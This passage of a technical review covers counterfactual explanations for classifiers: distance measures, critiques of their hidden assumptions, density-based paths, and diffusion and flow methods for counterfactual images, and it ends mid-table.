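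MAD weighting also fails for yes-or-no features, because the formula divides by the MAD, which is zero unless exactly half the people have each value. Gower distance handles such features more easily. It divides a change in a number by that feature's range in the data, counts a change of category as 1 and no change as 0, and then averages over all features. Switching from renting to owning a home therefore counts as much as going from the lowest income in the data to the highest. A single very high income can also widen the range so much that other people's raises count for little.

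Another option is to measure changes in percentiles. Let *Qₖ*(*v*) be the share of the population whose value for feature *k* is at most *v*. Ustun and colleagues use the maximum percentile shift,

max over *k* of |*Qₖ*(*x′ₖ*) − *Qₖ*(*xₖ*)|

Distance can also be measured as the largest percentile shift in any one feature. If the smallest distance that would get an applicant the loan is 0.25, she must move at least one feature past a quarter of the population. This is easier to interpret than a distance of 1.5 median absolute deviations. It also depends on where she starts, because a £5,000 raise moves her past many people in the middle of the income distribution but very few near the top. Since only the largest shift counts, the measure behaves like L∞ and may spread a change over several features.

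The Mahalanobis distance takes account of features that tend to rise and fall together. Its formula is

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = √((*x′* − *x*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x′* − *x*))

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together. Suppose *a* and *b* each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by 1 is a distance of 1.05. Raising only one of them by 1 is a distance of 1.67, even though it is the smaller change under L1 and L2, and raising one while lowering the other is a distance of 3.16. For the applicant who needs three points, the nearest counterfactual now raises *a* by 1.02 and *b* by 0.95, where L2 gave 1.2 and 0.6.

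The Mahalanobis distance favours combinations of feature values that are common in the data, but the resulting explanations change more features. It also uses one set of correlations for the whole dataset, so a point in an empty space between two groups of people can still count as near. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) builds on an earlier method, DACE, which adds a second score partly for this reason. This score, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours. Neither score includes a causal model. If salary and savings are correlated, raising both together adds little distance, whether salary determines savings or savings determine salary.

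Lucic and Haned also try cosine distance, which measures changes in the proportions between features. For the applicant with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, multiplying both values by 10/7 gets her approved at a cosine distance of zero. Multiplying both by a thousand does the same, so cosine distance must be combined with a separate limit on the size of the change.

### Five law students and three measures

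Wachter and colleagues compared three distances on their law-school network, whose inputs are race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score (LSAT). They searched for changes to the inputs that would make the network predict an average grade, using each distance in turn: squared L2 on the raw numbers, L2 after adjusting for each feature's standard deviation, and L1 divided by MAD. The table gives the GPA and LSAT in each counterfactual, with race restricted to 0 or 1.

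| Actual GPA, LSAT | Raw L2 | Normalised L2 | L1 divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

The network predicted that the student with a GPA of 3.7 and an LSAT of 48 would do better than average, so her counterfactuals make her record worse. With distance measured on the raw numbers, her GPA falls to −1.6, which is impossible. After normalisation, her GPA hardly moves and her LSAT falls to 33.1. With L1 and the MAD, her GPA stays at 3.7 and her LSAT falls to 32.4. For the two black students, in the third and fourth rows, all three searches also change race to white.

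The linear rules explain most of this table. Under raw L2, changes are proportional to the weights, and for all five students the GPA moves between 2.2 and 2.7 times as far as the LSAT. One GPA point therefore affects this network's output about as much as two and a half LSAT points. At that rate, the changes for the student with the 3.7 GPA, 5.3 GPA points and 2.1 LSAT points, are equivalent to about 15.4 LSAT points, close to the 15.6 points that the L1 search subtracted from the LSAT. The two explanations have nearly the same effect on the network's output, but one changes mostly the GPA and the other changes only the LSAT.

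Raw L2 distance counts a one-point change in GPA the same as a one-point change in LSAT score, although GPAs differ between students by a point or so and LSAT scores by tens of points. Dividing each change by the feature's spread corrects this. It also removes GPA from all five explanations in the last column, so a student who saw only that column might conclude that the network ignores GPA.

### Why no scale is neutral

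Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object to any scale taken from the training data. By their account, most of the literature had settled on the L1 distance scaled by the median absolute deviation (MAD). They find this somewhat arbitrary for the person who has to act on the explanation. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, while another's might put the figure at $10,000.

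Suppose two lenders apply the same rule to an applicant and differ only in who their other customers are. At either lender, $15,000 more income or two more years in her job would get her approved. At the first, the extra income is three units away and the extra time is two, so the explanation is that she should have been in her job longer. At the second, the extra income is only one and a half units away, so the explanation is that her income should have been higher.

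The explanation depends on the reference point as well as the scale. US credit law requires lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal. The official guidance suggests finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. This method identifies the applicant's greatest weaknesses, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives the easiest change that would have led to approval.

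Barocas and colleagues identify three other assumptions behind such explanations:

- *A change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.* If an applicant needs either $5,000 more income or six more months in her job, and the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she might as well just wait. If she needs the loan now and can change jobs, income may be the more useful feature to mention.
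- *The decision can be considered separately from the rest of her life.* Advice to stay in a job for the sake of a loan is bad advice for someone who needs another employer's health insurance. She may also change something the explanation left out. If it mentions only income and debt, she has no reason to avoid a career change that would reset her years in the job.
- *The model is stable, consistent in direction and limited to two outcomes.* Lenders retrain their models. A model may favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so that someone who overshoots the target loses out. And lenders also set interest rates, so the change that gets an applicant an expensive loan may not help her get a cheap one.

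One proposal for the problem of scale is to measure the burden of a change on the person, in money, effort or time. In the linear rule, if each unit of change in feature *k* places a burden *cₖ* on her, the least burdensome way across the boundary is to change the feature with the largest |*wₖ*|/*cₖ*. Dividing by the MAD is a special case that treats a feature as easier to change the more people differ in it. But a wide spread of incomes in the population does not make it easy for one person to raise hers.

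The same change can be harder for one person than for another, so one option is to ask people how hard each change would be and use their answers as the penalties in the program by Ustun and colleagues. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses the preferences of the person seeking the decision. Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can state everything that would make a change hard for them. A lender could fill the gaps by collecting information about their health, family and plans, but people would then have to give up privacy to get advice meant to increase their control over their lives.

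Another answer is to use several distance measures and let the person choose. Lucic and Haned generate separate counterfactuals under different measures and describe the result as a menu. They also prefer not to exclude features such as age in advance, since people should be able to find out that a decision depended on their age and object to it. Barocas and colleagues agree that a varied set lets people draw on what they know about their own lives. However, each additional counterfactual reveals more of a lender's model, so lenders have a reason to give out only a few. Focusing on easy changes can also hide the fact that a decision depended mainly on something nobody can change, however distance is measured.

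*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* gives little evidence that people broadly agree with any of the standard measures. In the study, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Over the whole set, the correlations of L1 distance and the number of changed features with the overall rating were no stronger than 0.1 in either direction. For mushrooms, both measures had moderate to strong negative correlations with some ratings. For obesity, most of the metrics' correlations were positive, and for heart disease none was significant. Combining up to seven metrics did not reliably predict the ratings. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could detect only large effects, but a measure that could substitute for human judgement should have produced one.

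### Distance along a path through the data

The measures so far compare two points and ignore what lies between them. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argue in *FACE* that this leads to useless and sometimes offensive advice, such as telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double his salary. Other people earn that much, so the target is plausible, but he may have no realistic way to reach it without first acquiring new skills.

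Poyiadzi and colleagues compare four counterfactuals for the same input. *A* is the nearest under L2 and *B* lies well inside the new class, but hardly any real cases are near either of them. *C* and *D* both lie among many real cases. *C* is closer to the input than *D*, but a region with few cases separates it from the input. An unbroken series of real cases connects the input to *D*, which they consider the best explanation.

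To find such points, FACE builds a network of the training cases and links those that are close together. The length of the link between cases *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* is

*wᵢⱼ* = *f*(*p*((*xᵢ* + *xⱼ*)/2)) × ‖*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*‖

where *p* is the estimated density of the data at the midpoint and *f* is a function that gets larger as density falls. In their experiments it is −log. The program then uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest routes, to reach a case that the classifier puts in the desired class with enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough region.

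For example, two steps of length 1 through a region with density 0.05 have a total length of 2 × 3.0 = 6.0. Four such steps through a region with density 0.5 have a total length of 4 × 0.69 = 2.8. FACE takes the second route, although it is twice as long in ordinary distance.

Users can remove links between cases that would require an impossible change, such as getting younger. They can also weight changes differently, for instance by making a change of job count twice as much as a change of marital status, but the program then has to rebuild the network. The result also depends on how close two cases must be to be linked. In Poyiadzi and colleagues' tests on artificial data, strict settings produced no counterfactual, looser settings produced a good counterfactual, and even looser settings produced a bad one.

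Every point on a FACE path is a training case, so FACE never returns an impossible person, but it may return someone much further past the boundary than necessary. It can also need a lot of memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* used a version whose memory use grows with the square of the number of cases, and so ran it on only a fraction of the data. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) also weights path length by density, but applies the weighting to every small segment of a continuous path.

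A dense path is only indirect evidence that a change is feasible. The cases along it are usually different people at one point in time, so the data do not show that any of them moved from one position to the next. A person cannot go from age 50 to age 30, however many cases lie along the path, so FACE also needs conditions from the user to rule out such changes.

### Counterfactuals with no real cases behind them

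Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, also look for a connection to real cases, but in the counterfactual's class. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that the classifier assigns to the new class but that contains no correctly classified training case of that class.

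To find such pockets, they measured the distance from each input to the nearest correctly classified case of the other class. They filled a ball of that radius around the input with random points, kept those that the classifier assigned to the other class, and linked the ones that lay close together. They counted a group of points as unjustified if it did not link to any real case, even after they extended the search outwards.

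In tests of random forests and one support vector machine on small datasets, between 29% and 81% of inputs had at least one such pocket nearby. Pockets are therefore common, but this doesn't show that explanations usually land in them. The average share of counterfactual points around an input that were unjustified ranged from 0.05% in the iris flower data to 27% in data on reoffending. Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing search methods on the inputs where this share was above 25%. Between 63% and 100% of the resulting counterfactuals were justified, depending on the method and dataset, and on the reoffending data at least 94% were. A method that changes as few features as possible did at least as well as the other two on every dataset, so the choice of measure also matters here.

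An unjustified counterfactual is still valid, since the classifier does return the other class. Whether it is a bad explanation depends on who needs it. Laugel and colleagues have in mind a doctor, for whom an explanation with no basis in actual medical cases would be useless or even dangerous. But someone testing the classifier would want to find faults such as an isolated pocket.

More recent work measures both the distance to the boundary and the support from real cases. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, studied classifiers for images, text and combinations of the two. In each, a pretrained network called an encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, and a linear layer then assigns the class. For every input they calculated two quantities:

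- *Boundary distance* is the gap between the scores of the top two classes, divided by the steepness with which that gap changes. For the applicant who was three points short, this gives 3/√(2² + 1²) = 1.34, the same as her L2 distance.
- *Local support* is the distance to the 20th nearest example of the class with the second highest score. A small value means that many such examples are close by.

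Each search for a change of class had a fixed radius and number of steps. Models with almost the same accuracy gave very different results. On handwritten digits, two models differed by one percentage point in accuracy and by 65 points in how often the search succeeded. On chest X-rays, the gaps were 1 and 27 points. Differences in scale may explain part of this. The radius was the same for all encoders on a dataset, but the encoders need not use the same scale, so the same radius could be a long distance for one and a short distance for another.

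A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the linear layer. The success rate still varied widely, although accuracy hardly changed. When Gemou and colleagues penalised large weights more heavily, the average boundary distance changed, and success rates were lower when the distance was larger. Boundary distance predicted success much better than accuracy did, and adding local support improved the prediction further.

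Some searches changed the class but ended far from any examples of the new class, much like the unjustified counterfactuals of Laugel and colleagues. In two trials with handwritten digits, adding a reward for approaching real examples of the new class made a failed search succeed. When the search tried to turn an 8 into a 3, the reward cut the final distance to real 3s from 11.3 to 6.1. All these searches change the encoder's list of numbers, so they do not yet produce an altered image that a person could look at.

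### Which properties can hold together

A better distance measure can make a counterfactual easier to carry out, sparser or more plausible. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no distance measure can provide certain other properties. They use a small classifier that decides where to take a friend based on the temperature and her favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
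| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Suppose it is freezing, the friend likes reading and the classifier chooses the cinema. The counterfactual "If she had liked skiing, the classifier would have chosen the mountain" is true, but only because it is freezing. On a mild day, the classifier would choose the cinema even for a friend who likes skiing. "If it had been hot, the classifier would have chosen somewhere else" is true whatever she likes.

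Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation. The table shows the single values that each type gives for this case.

| Type | What the values must do | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | appear in every case that gets "cinema" | none |
| Local necessary | belong to this case, and every alternative to them changes the decision | none |
| Global sufficient | never appear in a case that gets "cinema" | hot |
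| Sceptical sufficient | never appear in a case that gets "cinema", and be new to this case | hot |
| Credulous sufficient | be new to this case and change its decision | hot; skiing |

Every method that picks the nearest input under some distance provably gives credulous sufficient explanations, whatever the distance. The same is true of some methods that minimise the number of features. The distance determines whether the answer is "hot" or "skiing", but no such method guarantees that the answer will hold for anyone else.

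The proof uses nine properties that an explanation method might have. Amgoud and Cooper list seven combinations that no method can satisfy for all classifiers, and show that all other combinations are possible, except those in which one property implies another. All seven include the requirement that the method answer every question. Without that requirement, the other eight properties are trivially compatible, because a method that never answers satisfies them all.

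Two of the seven incompatibilities matter most for nearest-counterfactual methods. The first is that a method cannot always give an answer, use only values that are new to the case, and guarantee that those values rule out the original decision in every other case. For example, suppose a classifier has two yes-or-no features and accepts a case only when they differ. An applicant with "no" for both is refused. Changing either feature to "yes" gets her accepted, but neither change guarantees acceptance for others, because "yes" for both is also refused. The second is that a method cannot always give a non-empty answer, use only new values, and give the same answer to everyone with the same decision.

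However, a method can always give new values that change the decision in the case at hand, as nearest-counterfactual methods do. Amgoud and Cooper think necessary explanations would often suit people better, because one short statement covers all the alternatives. For example, "If it had not been hot, you would not have gone to the beach" covers both mild and freezing weather. But such a statement may not exist, as the cinema example shows.

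## Generating counterfactual images

A search that works well on tables usually fails on photographs because it returns a picture that looks the same as the original, even though the classifier puts it in another class. Methods for images therefore add information about what real pictures look like, taken from other photographs or from a generator, which is a model trained to produce images. This makes the changes visible, but some of them may come from the added source and have nothing to do with the classifier.

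### Changes too small to see

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits. They then took an image of a 9 that the network had classified correctly and used the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues to alter it so that the network would classify it as a 7. The network gave the resulting image a very high probability of being a 7, but to a person it looks almost the same as the original 9.

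This is an adversarial example, an input with a slight change that makes a classifier get it wrong. Such examples are easy to find because images have so many features. A colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 brightness values, each from 0 to 255. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of these values and the weights have an average size of *m*. Moving one value from 0 to 255 changes the score by about 255*m*. Moving every value by a single step, which nobody would notice, changes the score by 49,152*m* if each step is in the direction that raises it. This is as much as moving about 193 values from 0 to 255.

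Over such short distances, a neural network's score often behaves almost like a weighted sum. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, relies on this. It computes the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, then raises or lowers every pixel by the same small amount, depending on which moves the score in the desired direction.

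The altered 9 meets the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation because it is valid and extremely close to the original. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, point out that looking only for the nearest input with a different class means looking for an adversarial example. Another distance measure would spread the change differently over the pixels, but would not by itself make it meaningful. Altmeyer and colleagues also tried a method that repeatedly alters the most influential pixels, and its result looked like an adversarial example too.

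### What an invisible change explains

A counterfactual for a loan applicant, such as raising her income from £30,000 to £45,000, is easy to understand. The counterfactual for the image of the 9 is a correct list of tiny differences in brightness, but nobody can turn it into a sentence like "a magpie has white colouring". Oueslati and colleagues consider such results untrustworthy because they do not show which features would actually have to change.

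Altmeyer and colleagues warn, by contrast, that realistic counterfactuals can make a classifier look more sensible than it is. If an invisible pattern can change the classifier's prediction, a counterfactual with a neatly drawn 7 hides this weakness. They want counterfactuals to be "only as plausible as the model permits".

Both positions seem right, but for different purposes. An engineer who wants to know whether somebody could fool the classifier needs the adversarial example. The example is less useful to someone who asks why the classifier labelled an ordinary photograph "crow" and not "magpie". The adversarial pattern shows that the classifier responds to something people cannot see, but it doesn't show how much the classifier also depends on the wings or the white feathers, which are the differences that occur in real photographs of birds.

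### Swapping regions between photographs

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), Goyal, Wu and colleagues proposed an early remedy, which was to take the new content from a real photograph of the other class. To explain why a network labels a photograph "crow" and not "magpie", their method passes that photograph and one of a magpie through the network's first layers. These layers turn each photograph into a coarse grid of cells and describe the contents of each cell with a list of numbers. The method replaces one of the crow's cells with one of the magpie's, runs the remaining layers and records the probability of "magpie". It tries every pair of cells, keeps the swap that gives the highest probability and repeats until the class changes. A grid of 7 by 7 cells allows 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible first swaps.

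The explanation consists of the two photographs with the swapped regions marked. It shows that the network would have classified the crow as a magpie if the crow's marked regions had looked like the magpie's. This directly uses the difference between the fact and the contrast case, which Miller found that most methods do not do.

Like DisCERN, which copies values from a similar person in a table, the method mixes two real cases. The mixture exists only as numbers inside the network. Pasting the same regions together as pixels could give a crow with a magpie's wing at the wrong angle. The result also depends on which magpie we choose. Sevellec and colleagues add that such methods need access to the training images and cannot tailor a minimal, plausible change to a given photograph.

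### Searching a generator's latent space

A generator can produce new content that fits the photograph. Many generators work with a latent space, a space of short codes that they can turn into images. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), one network compresses an image into a code and another reconstructs the image from it. Because the code is much shorter than the image, a small change to the code usually alters many pixels together, for instance by making a stroke thicker.

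The search then changes the code *z′* and not the pixels. If *G*(*z′*) is the image that the generator produces from *z′*, the program minimises

yloss(*f*(*G*(*z′*)), *y′*) + *λ* *d*(*G*(*z′*), *x*)

which is the familiar sum of a penalty for missing the target class and a penalty for distance. A scattered pattern of tiny brightness changes is no longer available if no code produces it. Altmeyer and colleagues used a method of this type, REVISE, on their 9, and the result looked much more like a 7 than the other counterfactuals did.

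The main weakness is that the generator may be unable to reproduce the original image. Some of the difference between the original and the counterfactual then comes from compression rather than the class. Oueslati and colleagues note that VAEs tend to produce blurry images. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, are often unstable to train.

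Some of these methods also need a lot of training. C3LT, which combines a VAE and a GAN, learns separate transformations for every pair of classes, and the number of pairs grows from 45 with ten classes to 499,500 with a thousand.

### Guiding a diffusion model

Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes an image *x*₀ with random noise *ε*:

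*xₜ* = √*āₜ* *x*₀ + √(1 − *āₜ*) *ε*

The number *āₜ* falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* increases, so *xₜ* goes from almost clean to almost pure noise. A network learns to predict the noise *ε* from *xₜ*. If we start with pure noise and repeatedly remove a little of the predicted noise, we get a new image. If we start with a partly noised photograph, the result keeps much of the photograph's layout but has new details. A counterfactual method uses the classifier's gradient to push these details towards the target class.

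An ordinary classifier learns from clean images, so its gradient for a noisy image can be useless. DiME, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), avoids this problem by estimating the clean image at every step. Each estimate requires a series of denoising steps, so one counterfactual takes around 1,800 steps. FastDiME estimates the clean image from a single noise prediction, which makes it about 20 times faster but gives a rougher image. ACE instead starts with an adversarial attack and uses the diffusion model's denoising to turn it into a visible change. *MaskDiME* (2026) limits the changes to a region that it derives from the classifier's gradients.

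Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, use a related generator that turns a noisy image into a clean one in a single pass, and they keep the noise at one level throughout. To turn an unsmiling face into one that the classifier labels "smiling", their program works as follows:

1. It mixes the photograph with random noise, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4.
2. It calculates how strongly each pixel of the current clean image affects the score for "smiling". It keeps the top 5% of pixels, discards all but the largest connected patch and widens that patch slightly. The clean image in the first round is the original photograph.
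3. It adds up three penalties on the clean image: for not being classified as smiling, for looking different from the original to a pretrained network, and for speckled changes. Their weights are 1, 0.2 and 0.01.
4. It traces the slope of this sum back to the noisy image and takes a small step that reduces the sum. The step changes only the current patch and the patches from earlier rounds.
5. The generator turns the noisy image into a new clean one.
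6. The program keeps the generated pixels inside the current patch, blends them in at the edge and copies everything else from the original photograph.
7. It runs the classifier on the result. If the probability of "smiling" is at least 0.85, it stops. Otherwise it goes back to step 2, for up to 15 rounds in all.

The size of the step in the noisy image depends on how much remains to be done. After the first round, it is

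0.02 × *k*/14 × (0.85 − *p*)/0.85

where *k* counts the rounds already completed and *p* is the current probability of the target class. After seven rounds, a probability of 0.34 gives a step of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.006, but a probability of 0.68 gives only 0.002. Over 99% of the successful searches finished within ten rounds.

The amount of noise limits what the program can change. With 20% noise instead of 40%, the class switched in 87% of cases instead of 99.9%. With 80% noise, the rate was still 99.9%, but the faces were less realistic and more of their other attributes changed.

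FiRe aims for a probability of 0.85. With two classes, the decision switches at 0.5, so this target takes the image well past the boundary, and FiRe does not look for the nearest counterfactual. But when Zeng and colleagues removed the early stop, the program made more unnecessary changes and the images became less realistic.

### Measuring image quality

Papers on counterfactual images usually report four kinds of measure:

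- *Validity* often goes by the name of flip rate.
- *Realism* is usually the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained network converts real and generated images into lists of features, and the FID compares the two sets' averages *μ* and covariances Σ: |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½), where tr adds up a table's diagonal entries. It is zero if both are the same.
- *Closeness* can be a distance between pixels. For faces, it is often the share of cases in which a face-recognition network takes the original and the counterfactual for the same person.
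- *Sparsity* is often the average number of attributes that change besides the target, such as hair colour or glasses.

Zeng and colleagues compared methods on the task of adding or removing a smile in 256 by 256 pixel portraits. DiVE (2021) searches a latent space, and the other methods in the table use diffusion or a related generator.

| Method | FID | Same person | Other attributes changed | Valid |
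|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | 107.0 | 35.7% | 7.41 | not reported |
| DiME | 18.1 | 96.7% | 2.63 | 97.0% |
| ACE | 3.2 | 100% | 1.56 | 95.0% |
| MaskDiME | 2.5 | 100% | 1.41 | 99.4% |
| FiRe | 2.0 | 100% | 1.22 | 99.9% |

Counterfactual images have clearly improved since DiVE, whose output the face-recognition network usually failed to match to the original person. The differences between the latest methods are small, and two of them, MaskDiME and FiRe, come largely from the same research group.

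However, an adversarial example could score well on every measure in this table. It switches the class, looks like a real photograph, shows the same person and leaves the hair and glasses unchanged. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) therefore report neither the FID nor pixel distance in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They note that the FID evaluates a whole set of images rather than a single explanation, and that pixel distance favours many small changes spread over the picture, from which the user learns nothing.

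They use the non-adversarial rate instead. They train a second network to imitate the classifier, then measure what share of the counterfactuals that change the classifier's prediction also change the imitation's. If 80 of 100 counterfactuals change the classifier's prediction and 60 of those also change the imitation's, the rate is 75%. A pattern that exploits the particular weights of one network should fail on the other.

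The results depend heavily on the classifier. Bender and colleagues tested a blond-hair classifier trained on data they had skewed so that hair colour and sex were almost perfectly correlated. Only 33% of ACE's successful counterfactuals and 20% of DiME's also switched the imitation's prediction. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) reports 98% for ACE and 90% for DiME on a smile classifier trained on data without this skew.

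A high rate does not prove that a person would understand the change, because some adversarial patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data. Bender and colleagues acknowledge this and give more weight to a practical test. They retrain the classifier using the counterfactuals and measure whether it classifies real photographs better.

### Faster generation in 2026

FiRe produced 1,000 counterfactuals for smiles in 6.37 minutes, around three times as fast as MaskDiME. This time excludes training the generator, which took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours per dataset on four graphics processors. At least 99.9% of FiRe's counterfactuals were valid on each of the five tasks, which covered smiles and age in two sets of portraits and pacemakers in chest X-rays.

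Sevellec and colleagues' CounterFlow is more direct. It uses flow matching to train a network to predict how an image should move from one class to another. For example, it pairs each image that the classifier labels "frog" with a similar one that the classifier labels "ship". The network learns to predict the difference between the two images from points on the straight line between them. A second, smaller penalty pushes the result towards the class "ship". To explain a new image, CounterFlow follows the predicted direction for 40 short steps, with no search. *LeapFactual* (2025) also uses flow matching, but it moves an image's code back towards noise under the original class, then forward again under the target class.

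CounterFlow's counterfactuals were valid in 99.6% of cases for a digit classifier with 99.9% accuracy and in 100% for a classifier of ten kinds of animals and vehicles with 94.8% accuracy. On the animals and vehicles, FastDiME needed about 900 times as much computation per image as CounterFlow, and only 16% of its counterfactuals were valid. FastDiME's validity had been 99% for smiles in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, so success on faces is weak evidence that a method will work on other pictures. CounterFlow's images are at most 32 by 32 pixels, and Sevellec and colleagues have yet to test it on larger ones.

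Bender and colleagues make their edits in the representation of a pretrained image model such as CLIP. Their method, DiDAE, converts a photograph into a list of numbers *z* and moves it along a direction *v* that may stand for one visible property, such as hair colour:

*z′* = *z* + *δv*

A diffusion model then turns *z′* back into a photograph. DiDAE fits a linear equation to the classifier's outputs to decide whether to raise or lower the property, then moves it to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images. It doesn't search for the smallest change, and no step requires a gradient.

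On an artificial task with grey squares, DiDAE produced 47.8 counterfactuals per second, about 2,400 times as many as SCE, a gradient-based method. On the skewed classifier for blond hair, DiDAE produced 14.3 per second and SCE 0.02. Both methods explained a ResNet-18, a standard, medium-sized image network. SCE succeeded more often, switching the decisions of both the hair classifier and its imitation for 96.5% of photographs, compared with 58.9% for DiDAE. But many of SCE's changes were masks and textures that do not look like parts of a face, while DiDAE usually changed the hair colour or the person's sex in a way that looked photographic. The classifier used both properties, so changing only one often did not change its decision.

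Zeid and Bender's method, SCE-LITE-HQ, avoids training a generator for each dataset. It uses Stable Diffusion 3, an existing general image generator, and can produce counterfactuals of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The method also worked on a cancer classifier when used with a generator for tissue images.

### When the generator supplies the change

At high resolution, SCE-LITE-HQ's counterfactuals for a classifier of blond hair revealed blue eyes as a related feature. Zeid and Bender take this as evidence that the classifier relies on eye colour. It may well do so, since blond hair and blue eyes often occur together in the data. But a generator can learn the same connection from its own training images, and might change the eyes to match the hair even if eye colour didn't affect the classifier's output. The counterfactual is valid in either case. To test whether the classifier relies on eye colour,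 we would have to restore the original eyes, keep the new hair and run the classifier again.

An unexpected change can come from the generator or reveal a fault in the classifier. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that switches from "blond" to "non-blond" when the method darkens the hair, but also when it adds a beard. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) distinguishes true counterfactuals from false ones. The beard would be a false counterfactual because it changes the predicted class without changing the hair color. It still shows how the classifier behaves, and a method that allowed only sensible changes would have missed it.

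CounterFlow produces intermediate pictures between the original and the counterfactual. In most of the examples that Sevellec and colleagues display, the class switches early in this sequence, and the remaining steps make the result more plausible. Much of the change may therefore be unnecessary for the decision, and someone who compares only the first and last pictures cannot tell which differences switched the class.

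Another problem with CounterFlow is that it learns from images that the classifier has sorted into classes. A digit classifier with 99.9% accuracy sorts them almost exactly as a person would, so another equally accurate classifier would provide nearly the same examples, even if it relied on different parts of the digits. Only the extra penalty for missing the target class depends on how the particular classifier responds to altered images.

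Some methods rely partly or entirely on the gradient of a model other than the original classifier. DVCE, a diffusion method from 2022, combines the classifier's gradient with that of a second classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. Zeid and Bender train a smoother copy of the classifier and follow the copy's gradient. For the blond-hair classifier, this raised the non-adversarial rate from 44.4% to 86.7%. The improvement is hard to interpret because the network used to evaluate the results was trained similarly to the copy. Checking validity doesn't resolve this, since many different changes can switch the original classifier's prediction and the copy influences which of them the search finds. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids using an attack-resistant model by keeping only the parts of the original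 classifier's gradient that fall in important regions.

Bender and colleagues measured how often predictions from a linear copy of a classifier fail. The classifier distinguished fireboats from lifeboats, and they had filtered its training data so that a jet of water revealed the class. The copy predicted that changing the water jet would switch the class in 444 cases. After DiDAE turned these edits into images, the real classifier switched in 109 cases, and a further check confirmed in 92 of those that the intended property had changed. For another direction, which an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire", the copy predicted 309 switches, but only four passed both checks. Based on the copy's predictions alone, "hertfordshire" would have looked like the second most important property.

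### Faithful and plausible counterfactuals

Altmeyer and colleagues define this conflict formally. Fidelity cannot distinguish between their three versions of the 7, because the network labels all of them "7". They therefore define faithfulness as consistency with what the classifier has learned about the data. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the real images of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the images that the classifier associates with that class.

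To obtain such images, they use the classifier as a generator. Let the energy *E*(*x*) be minus the classifier's score for the target class. The program starts with random noise and repeats

*x* ← *x* − (*s*²/2) ∇*E*(*x*) + *s* *r*

where ∇*E* is the slope of the energy, *s* sets the step size and *r* is fresh random noise. Each step moves the image towards a higher score, with some randomness so that different runs give different images. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these generated images, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the target class. The same method works for tables.

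Their own method, ECCCo, searches for a counterfactual that has low energy, stays close to the original and leaves the classifier with little uncertainty about the class. It uses no separate generator. The table compares ECCCo with REVISE and with the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
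| House prices, ordinary networks | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| House prices, networks that also model the data | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Digits, ordinary network | Wachter | 0.247 | 0.344 |
| | REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 |
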